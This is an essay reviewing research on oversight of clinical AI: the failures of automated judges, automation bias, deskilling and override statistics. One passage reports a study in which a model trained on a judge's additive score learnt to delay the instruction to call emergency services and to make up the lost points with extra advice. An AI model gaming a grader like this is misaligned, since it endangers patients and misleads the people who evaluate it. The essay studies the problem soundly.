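Experts can't review everything that language models write. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Developers therefore use *automated judges*, language models that score another model's output against written criteria. Clinicians rate a modest number of notes, the developer adjusts the judge until its scores match theirs, and the judge then scores thousands more. The judge can reproduce any faults in the clinicians' ratings.

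*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* is a perspective article that reports no new experiment, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints. But the studies it collects show that a judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still miss unsafe cases. Suppose clinicians consider 5 of 100 notes unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with them on 95, and so does a judge that flags all 5 unsafe notes and 5 safe ones. In a study of advice on treating children, judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when the choice was pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

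Judges are particularly poor at noticing omissions, such as when a drafted note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returned. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs in which the judges were good at catching added or changed facts but did barely better than guessing when a fact had been deleted. Telling them to check for completeness did not solve the problem. Detection partly recovered when the judges compared each fact in the transcript with the note.

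A judge can also change after clinicians have approved it. Its vendor may update the underlying language model without renaming the product, and the developer may revise the criteria or readjust the judge to match new ratings. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

To detect such changes, a developer can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already rated and have the judge score them again at intervals. Because the notes and ratings stay the same, the judge must have changed if its agreement with the ratings falls by more than chance would explain. But a fixed set can't show whether the judge scores new notes correctly. Suppose an update makes the note-writing system leave out follow-up instructions. If none of the old notes have that fault, the judge can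 pass faulty new notes while its results on the old ones stay the same. Clinicians therefore have to rate new notes as well.

| Agreement on the fixed notes | Agreement on fresh notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | The note-writing system or the patients have changed, and the judge copes badly with the new notes |
| Falls | Falls | The judge has changed, and perhaps the notes too |
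| Falls | Steady | The judge has changed in a way that doesn't affect current notes much |

The clinicians should assess a note before they see the judge's verdict on it, for the same reason that radiologists should label a scan before they see the model's answer. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that automated checks could clear low-risk outputs and send uncertain ones to clinicians, which would save a great deal of time. Abou Mrad and colleagues object that a judge can't refer a failure it doesn't detect. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed, which would answer much of that objection but use up some of the time saved. Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose a cumulative sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. An alarm would be a reason to examine the judge, the note-writing system and the mix of patients, since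 any of them could be the cause.

The risk is greater when developers use the judge's scores to train a model or to choose between versions, because they then favour whatever scores well, including errors the judge doesn't detect. In one study of medical consultations, the judge's score was a sum of points for separate items. The model learnt to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding more advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, according to physicians' criteria that weren't used in its training. The study didn't measure harm to patients.

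A team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score can cause the same problem without training anything. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases not used during development, with assessors who don't know which version wrote each note. They cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used automated judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judge, and the others used a median of three experts.

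## What happens to the measurements when experts defer to the model?

Overrides and acceptances are useful evidence about a model's errors only if someone knows the catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers catch. That rate can change while the model stays the same. Reviewers who have seen several hundred good suggestions may start to check less closely. If they do, every measure based on their decisions changes, and some improve.

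### The arithmetic of deferral

As before, the model errs at rate *e*, and people fix a share *c* of its errors but wrongly change a share *w* of its correct outputs. The system error, or share of final decisions that are wrong, is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

People depart from the model when they correct an error or spoil a correct output. The share of final decisions that match the model's output is therefore

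agreement = 1 − [*ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*].

Suppose a model gets 10% of 10,000 cases wrong. At first its users catch 60% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct outputs. Two years later they catch 20% and overturn 0.5%.

| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that users correct | 600 | 200 |
| Correct outputs that users overturn | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong final decisions | 580 (5.8%) | 845 (8.45%) |
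| Agreement with the model | 92.2% | 97.55% |

The model's accuracy has not changed, and the number of wrong decisions has risen by nearly half. But scoring the model against the final decisions gives an error rate that fell from 7.8% to 2.45%.

Auditing the overrides wouldn't reveal the problem. At first 77% of them were right (600 of 780), and two years later 82% were (200 of 245), so an auditor would conclude that the staff's judgement had improved slightly. The 800 missed errors are among the outputs that staff accepted, which few organisations audit.

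Deference distorts measurements of calibration in the same way. If the model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. Measured against the later decisions, it seems to be right nearly 98% of the time. A developer who recalibrated it on those records would raise its stated confidence to nearly 98%, which would overstate its accuracy and give users another reason to defer.

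An organisation with independent outcomes can detect the change, but slowly. By the formula used earlier for sepsis cases, it would need about 680 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in system error from 5.8% to 8.45%. The organisation may then blame the model and retrain it, although the model hasn't changed.

### What a falling override rate can mean

The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, so it falls if the model makes fewer errors, if people catch fewer of them, or if people overturn fewer correct outputs. A fall in the override rate alone doesn't show which of these happened. In the example, it fell from 7.8% to 2.45% because people deferred, and system error was 8.45%. It would have fallen just as far if people had kept catching 60% of errors and overturning 2% of correct outputs while the model's error rate dropped from 10% to 0.8%, but system error would then have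 been 2.3%.

The override rate is much more informative when the model's error rate is measured separately, because staff can correct an error only by overriding the model. If a blind test shows that the model is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in only 2.45%, at least 7.55% of final decisions must be wrong.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a study of a large US academic health system, shows how ambiguous such a fall is in practice. Between 2019 and 2022, the system's hospitals introduced an AI tool that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study covers 117,063 scans from before and after the tool's introduction. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year of use and about 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3%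 of cases throughout.

The radiologists may have learnt from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may also have developed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't rule out either explanation and add a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

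Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced, but this is only weak evidence that the extra agreement was harmless. The AI flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% changes about 19 decisions per 1,000 scans. Even if all 19 had been mistakes, leading some patients to take blood thinners for clots they didn't have, the overall death rate might hardly have changed.

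Follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologist or the AI was right either. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients had a follow-up scan.

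By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this difference is due to chance, because many radiologists read only a few scans a month. But if two busy radiologists see similar patients and one accepts every flag while the other rejects half, at least one of them is often wrong.

### Wrong suggestions to people who read scans

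Experimenters can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

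| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers deferred most, but even very experienced readers caught fewer than half of the errors. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop combines the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice. Sánchez also points out that no patient's treatment depended on the readings and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in clinical use. Frequent errors might have made the readers more suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share of rare errors. But readers might also take more care when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

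In a smaller experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image showed no cancer. Such errors are hard to find in override logs because the AI made no suggestion for the reader to reject.

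False alarms affected inexperienced readers most in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% when they read without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

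In the study of lung clots, doctors' experience had no clear relation to their agreement with the model. This doesn't contradict the experiments, since the hospital records combine justified and unjustified rejections. Doctors also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

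### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023), the largest of these experiments with radiologists, found something closer to the opposite problem. The study recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

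The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet showing them its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Participants did move their own stated probabilities towards the AI's. Their diagnoses got better when the AI's predictions were very confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses.

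Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own view, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. This alone would only have wasted some of the benefit. Radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, and the AI gives the same odds because of the same shadow. If the opinions were independent and the initial odds were even, the combined odds would be 9 to 1. But because both opinions rest on the same shadow, the AI has added almost no information, and the odds should stay near 3 to 1. A radiologist who moves towards 9 to 1 becomes too confident, which can make advice from a good model harmful.

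Dratsch and colleagues report results on cases with planted errors, while Agarwal and colleagues report an average over ordinary predictions. People can accept many wrong suggestions and also reject many right ones. Readers in the mammography experiment did both, and they rated about a fifth of the images incorrectly even when the suggestion was right.

### Warnings, explanations and stated confidence

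Training doctors about AI doesn't reliably prevent deference. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

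Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers for diagnosis, use of evidence and next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average that includes the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the errors' effect.

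Warning experts that a model is unreliable may do little to stop them from deferring to it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice despite such a warning. A general warning doesn't identify which cases need checking, and clinicians can't double-check every case.

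Information about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

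The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The trial may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. There is no particular reason to expect other language models to repeat a planted error, but they may well repeat one that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a much better test.

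Explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's natural errors in the output.

| Output from GPT-4 | Gain over no help, in percentage points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
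|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading. It looks like the list of alternatives that doctors make for themselves, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it seems complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

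The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the plain output, which gave hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain output), so the reasoning format was tested on only four wrong diagnoses. Its advantage over the plain output remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared when the analysis kept only cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

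### When deferring is right

It is reasonable to defer to a better judge. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources and 76% for those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most of the doctors would have scored higher on those cases by copying its answers.

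The formula for system error gives the exact condition. Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review improves on the model only if people correct more errors than they introduce:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

A good model produces far more correct outputs than errors, so reviewers have more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one. At an error rate of 10%, reviewers improve the results only if they catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn correct outputs. At 1%, the ratio must exceed 99. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors and overturn 2% of correct outputs improve the results only while the model's error rate is above 3.2%. If the developer reduces the error rate to 2%, the same reviewers will correct 120 errors in 10,000 cases and introduce 196, and the hospital would get better decisions by accepting every output.

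The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, reviewers can be worth having even if they raise the total number of mistakes, as long as the ones they correct are mostly missed cancers.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a more general version of this result and applies it to seven clinical datasets. Clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The paper's counts give the following rates.

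| Task | Wrong: clinician alone | Wrong: AI alone | Wrong: final decision | AI errors caught (*c*) | Correct AI outputs overturned (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 24% | 20% | 23% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart tracings | 41% | 30% | 34% | 29% | 17% |
| Spine X-rays | 21% | 22% | 12% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 27% | 17% | 22% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel inflammation | 22% | 19% | 20% | 39% | 10% |
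| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 17% | 20% | 16% | 63% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 23% | 27% | 20% | 42% | 5% |

The AI improved the clinicians' decisions in all seven tasks, but the clinicians improved on the AI in only three: spine X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. Campagner and colleagues explain the other four by a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians rejecting the AI's correct answers was a bigger problem. This caused more errors than deferring to its wrong answers in every task except colorectal lesions. In the knee study, clinicians kept their own wrong diagnosis against the AI's correct one 238 times, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times. Clinicians were asked to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which probably encouraged them to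 keep their own, so the balance may be different where the AI's answer comes first.

In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers each corrected about 2 of the 12 wrong suggestions and misjudged about 6 of the 28 right ones. They would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. Very experienced readers scored only slightly higher than they would have by copying.

None of this justifies deferring on every case. A written case contains only what its author thought relevant, whereas a doctor can examine the patient. The clinical history did help the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied. A model that is better on average may still be worse on a recognisable group of cases, so the condition on *e*, *c* and *w* needs to be checked separately for each group.

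In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose the model is confident about 8,000 and gets 160 of them wrong. It is uncertain about the other 2,000 and gets 840 of them wrong. In both groups, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct outputs.

| | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases | 96 | 157 |
| Uncertain cases | 504 | 23 |

If the reviewers accept every confident output and check only the uncertain ones, wrong decisions fall from 580 to 519. The override rate also falls, from 7.8% to 5.3%, but this time decisions improve. The scheme depends on the model's confidence predicting its errors well.

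Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by weighing diagnostic quality against the cost of radiologists' time. They would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer, because radiologists are bad at combining that answer with their own reading. If radiologists learnt to do this correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. Radiologists who don't see it also produce labels that are independent of the AI.

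Cases sent to the AI alone produce no such labels. When people accept every output, agreement is 100% regardless of the model's error rate. A hospital may be right to stop overriding a model with a 2% error rate. If a change in its patients later raises that rate to 10%, deferring is no longer right, but agreement will still be 100%.

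## Do experts lose the ability to catch errors?

Doctors who have accepted a good model's outputs for years may need to start checking them again, for example if the hospital's patients change and the model becomes less accurate. Whether they can depends on why they stopped correcting it. Some may still have the skill to catch its errors but defer to the model anyway. Others may have lost the skill through lack of practice, and those who trained with the model from the start may never have learned it. Each possibility needs a different kind of study.

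| | What has happened | A study that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The expert could find the error but accepts the output | Give the same experts similar cases with and without the model's advice |
| Loss of skill | The expert could once find the error and no longer can | Test experts without the model before and after a period of use, alongside colleagues who never used it |
| Failure to acquire skill | The trainee never learnt to find the error | Randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the model, then test everyone without it |

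Trainees improve with experience, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether working with a model slowed their learning. Suppose new radiologists catch 20% of a model's errors in their first month and 50% after a year of working with it. They might have reached 65% if they had trained without it.

Lost effort is also easy to mistake for lost skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, everyone began with three easy fraction problems, and about half then had GPT-5 available for the next 11. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The group that had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others.

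People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, but the AI group had practised less on the harder problems, and some may have stopped trying because their pay didn't depend on their answers. In an earlier experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, although the rules for excluding participants probably left the AI group with weaker ones. A hospital that tests its doctors on their first morning without a model could similarly mistake a drop in performance that disappears within a week for a lasting loss of skill.

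### Two studies of colonoscopy

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected polyps (growths) on the live video. Two studies measured how much endoscopists found without the software after they had started using it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software turned on and off automatically, depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

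In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with more than 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6, each with more than 1,000 | 7, each with 100 to 1,000 |
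| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The odds ratio is the odds of detection afterwards divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change. In Poland, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance would not easily explain. Detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group.

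### Explaining the Polish decline

The study wasn't randomised, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The four centres carried out 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms such as bleeding, and the decline remained. But the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could easily have missed a change in the mix of patients.

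Results with the AI switched on also suggest that something else had changed. In the second period, endoscopists using it detected adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the software helped in Poland too, and neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, detection with AI should have exceeded 28.4%. The shortfall of about three points could be due to chance, fewer adenomas to find, or doctors looking less carefully even with the AI on.

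Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, and the centres that started lowest fell much less. Regression to the mean may explain this difference, but it explains the overall decline only if the four centres together had an unusually good first period.

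Even if AI did cause the decline, loss of skill is an unlikely reason for it. The endoscopists had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each did only about 40 AI-assisted examinations in the second period, not counting the first weeks of use. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used detection software.

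In a published letter on the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a less worrying explanation that they call *skill reallocation*. Endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That would be a reasonable division of labour while the software is on, but it would leave a gap in polyp detection when the software is off.

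If the doctors did become less careful, this would affect other evaluations too. In the second period, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI appears to have raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI when the same doctors also examine the control patients. Random holdouts can overstate the benefit in the same way.

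### What the Norwegian result still allows

The Norwegian study is larger, and the researchers planned it in advance, but its non-significant result doesn't rule out a decline. For experienced endoscopists, the lower end of the interval for the odds ratio is 0.76. That would mean detection fell by about five points, from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as in the Polish study. At the upper end, detection would have risen by about two points. For inexperienced endoscopists, the interval ranges from a fall of about five points to a rise of nearly seven.

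The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because an odds ratio of 0.8 (a fall of about four percentage points) lies inside the Polish study's interval and both intervals in the Norwegian study.

The inexperienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3% could also hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven had low detection rates at the start and carried out only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the later average comes mostly from the other four. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for differences between endoscopists but not for changes in their patients. Patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes tend to raise detection. The doctors had also gained well over a year of experience, which could have raised detection further. Neither this study nor the Polish one had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used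 the software.

The endpoints also differ. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study excluded anything smaller than 5 mm and relied on the endoscopist's estimate of size, with no laboratory confirmation. If doctors had become worse only at spotting tiny adenomas, detection could have fallen in Poland while the Norwegian measure stayed the same. The Polish data fit this explanation to some extent, because advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas were so rare that the interval includes a decrease or increase of about half.

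Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore fade after endoscopists stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. However, the Norwegian study didn't test anyone without AI during the second phase, so it can't show that detection fell and then recovered. A lapse that lasted only a few weeks would also have had little effect on the average for the whole last phase.

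Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, and the endoscopists who already found the most adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. It is somewhat reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software, and that improvement could offset a loss of skill caused by using it.

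Evidence about other experts is more limited. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But flying by hand is a different skill from noticing that the autopilot is wrong. For sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling.

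### Learning with a model at hand

The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

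The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.010). They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Experienced people can therefore also fail to learn a skill when their work requires something new.

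The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had more practice at it. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, compared with one in the AI group. The breakdown by type of question was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

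| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The programmers chose these approaches themselves, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups were also tiny. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with fractions. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but these people had also chosen their own approach.

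Trials of AI designed for teaching give better results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learnt to classify breast ultrasound images. The average score was 52 for those who learnt with computer-aided diagnosis, 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, found that AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but found no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis.

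These results don't contradict Shen and Tamkin's, because a teaching tool can make trainees attempt the case before correcting them, whereas a tool built to finish the work lets them skip the attempt. Software used in ordinary care may still help some trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of endoscopists who trained with detection software. But the study compared only six endoscopists, using past records, so differences in talent could account for the result.

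Participants took Shen and Tamkin's quiz right after working with Trio for at most 35 minutes, so it can't show how skills change over a career. A programmer who needed Trio every day might soon catch up, while a trainee radiologist who always sees the model's answer first might fall further behind each year.

### From unaided skill to the catch rate

None of the detection rates measures how often doctors catch a model's errors. Suppose 100 patients have polyps, and the software marks a polyp in 90 of them. A doctor working alone finds a polyp in 77 of those 90 patients and in 3 of the 10 the software misses, for a total of 80. If the doctor finds the same polyps with the software on, the doctor catches 3 of the software's 10 misses, or 30%.

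A year later, the same doctor working alone finds polyps in only 74 patients, six fewer than before. If the software marks the polyps in all six patients the doctor now misses, it makes up for the decline and the catch rate is still 30%. If the software also misses the polyps in three of them, the catch rate falls to zero. The decline in unaided detection therefore doesn't show whether the catch rate has fallen. The catch rate could also fall without any loss of unaided skill, if the doctor defers to the software when it is on.

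The growths that software tends to miss therefore matter most, and the Polish study may have left some out because it didn't count sessile serrated lesions. These can also lead to cancer but look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree in their reply that detection could decline more for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

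Software also makes the opposite mistake, marking healthy tissue as a polyp. Rejecting a false mark takes a different skill from finding a polyp, and a detection rate is a poor measure of it. In another letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists mistook normal tissue for polyps more often when they had AI assistance. That experiment measured the immediate effect of the assistance, so it doesn't show that the endoscopists had lost any skill.

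Sánchez grades the evidence that doctors lose unaided skill as a "signal", the term for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That seems right for colonoscopy, and the evidence on catching a model's errors is even weaker. The programming trial comes closest to testing this, because much of reviewing AI-written code is diagnosing faults. But its participants hadn't yet learnt the skill, and the quiz didn't test whether they would notice a mistake in the assistant's own code.

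A direct test would repeat the experiments with deliberately wrong advice on the same experts, before they start using a model and again a year or more later. It would compare them with colleagues who had worked without the model, and would also have the experts read similar cases unaided. If they still found the lesions on their own but missed them when the model was wrong, they would be deferring. If they had become worse than their colleagues at both reading cases unaided and catching the model's errors, they would probably have lost some of the skill, and asking them to check more carefully wouldn't be enough to restore the catch rate.

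## What happens when the experts leave?

Experts who defer to a model or lose some of their skill still catch some of its errors, but once they leave they catch none. Even if the model is unchanged and a test on stored data gives the same result, decisions can then get worse in three ways. Errors that the experts used to correct now take effect. Probabilities that were recalibrated while experts were preventing events become too low once the experts stop preventing those events. And inputs that depended on the experts' judgement disappear or change meaning.

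### Errors that nobody catches

With no reviewers, the system's error rate is the same as the model's. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, where reviewers at first caught 60% of the model's errors, their departure raises the number of wrong decisions from 580 to 1,000.

The rise is much smaller if the reviewers have already begun to defer. Two years later in that example, there are 845 wrong decisions before the reviewers leave, so their departure adds only 155. A manager who compares the figures from before and after the departure might conclude that the reviewers never contributed much, although they contributed a good deal until they started to defer. If the model had been wrong in only 2% of cases, decisions would have improved when the original reviewers left.

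Usually only some of the experts leave, and the effect depends on which ones. Suppose ten reviewers share the work equally. Two of them catch every error and the other eight catch half, which gives the same average of 60%. If the best two leave and the others take over their cases, the catch rate falls to 50% and wrong decisions rise from 580 to 680. The remaining eight may also do worse if they used to ask those two for advice, as Allegheny's call screeners did with colleagues in the same room.

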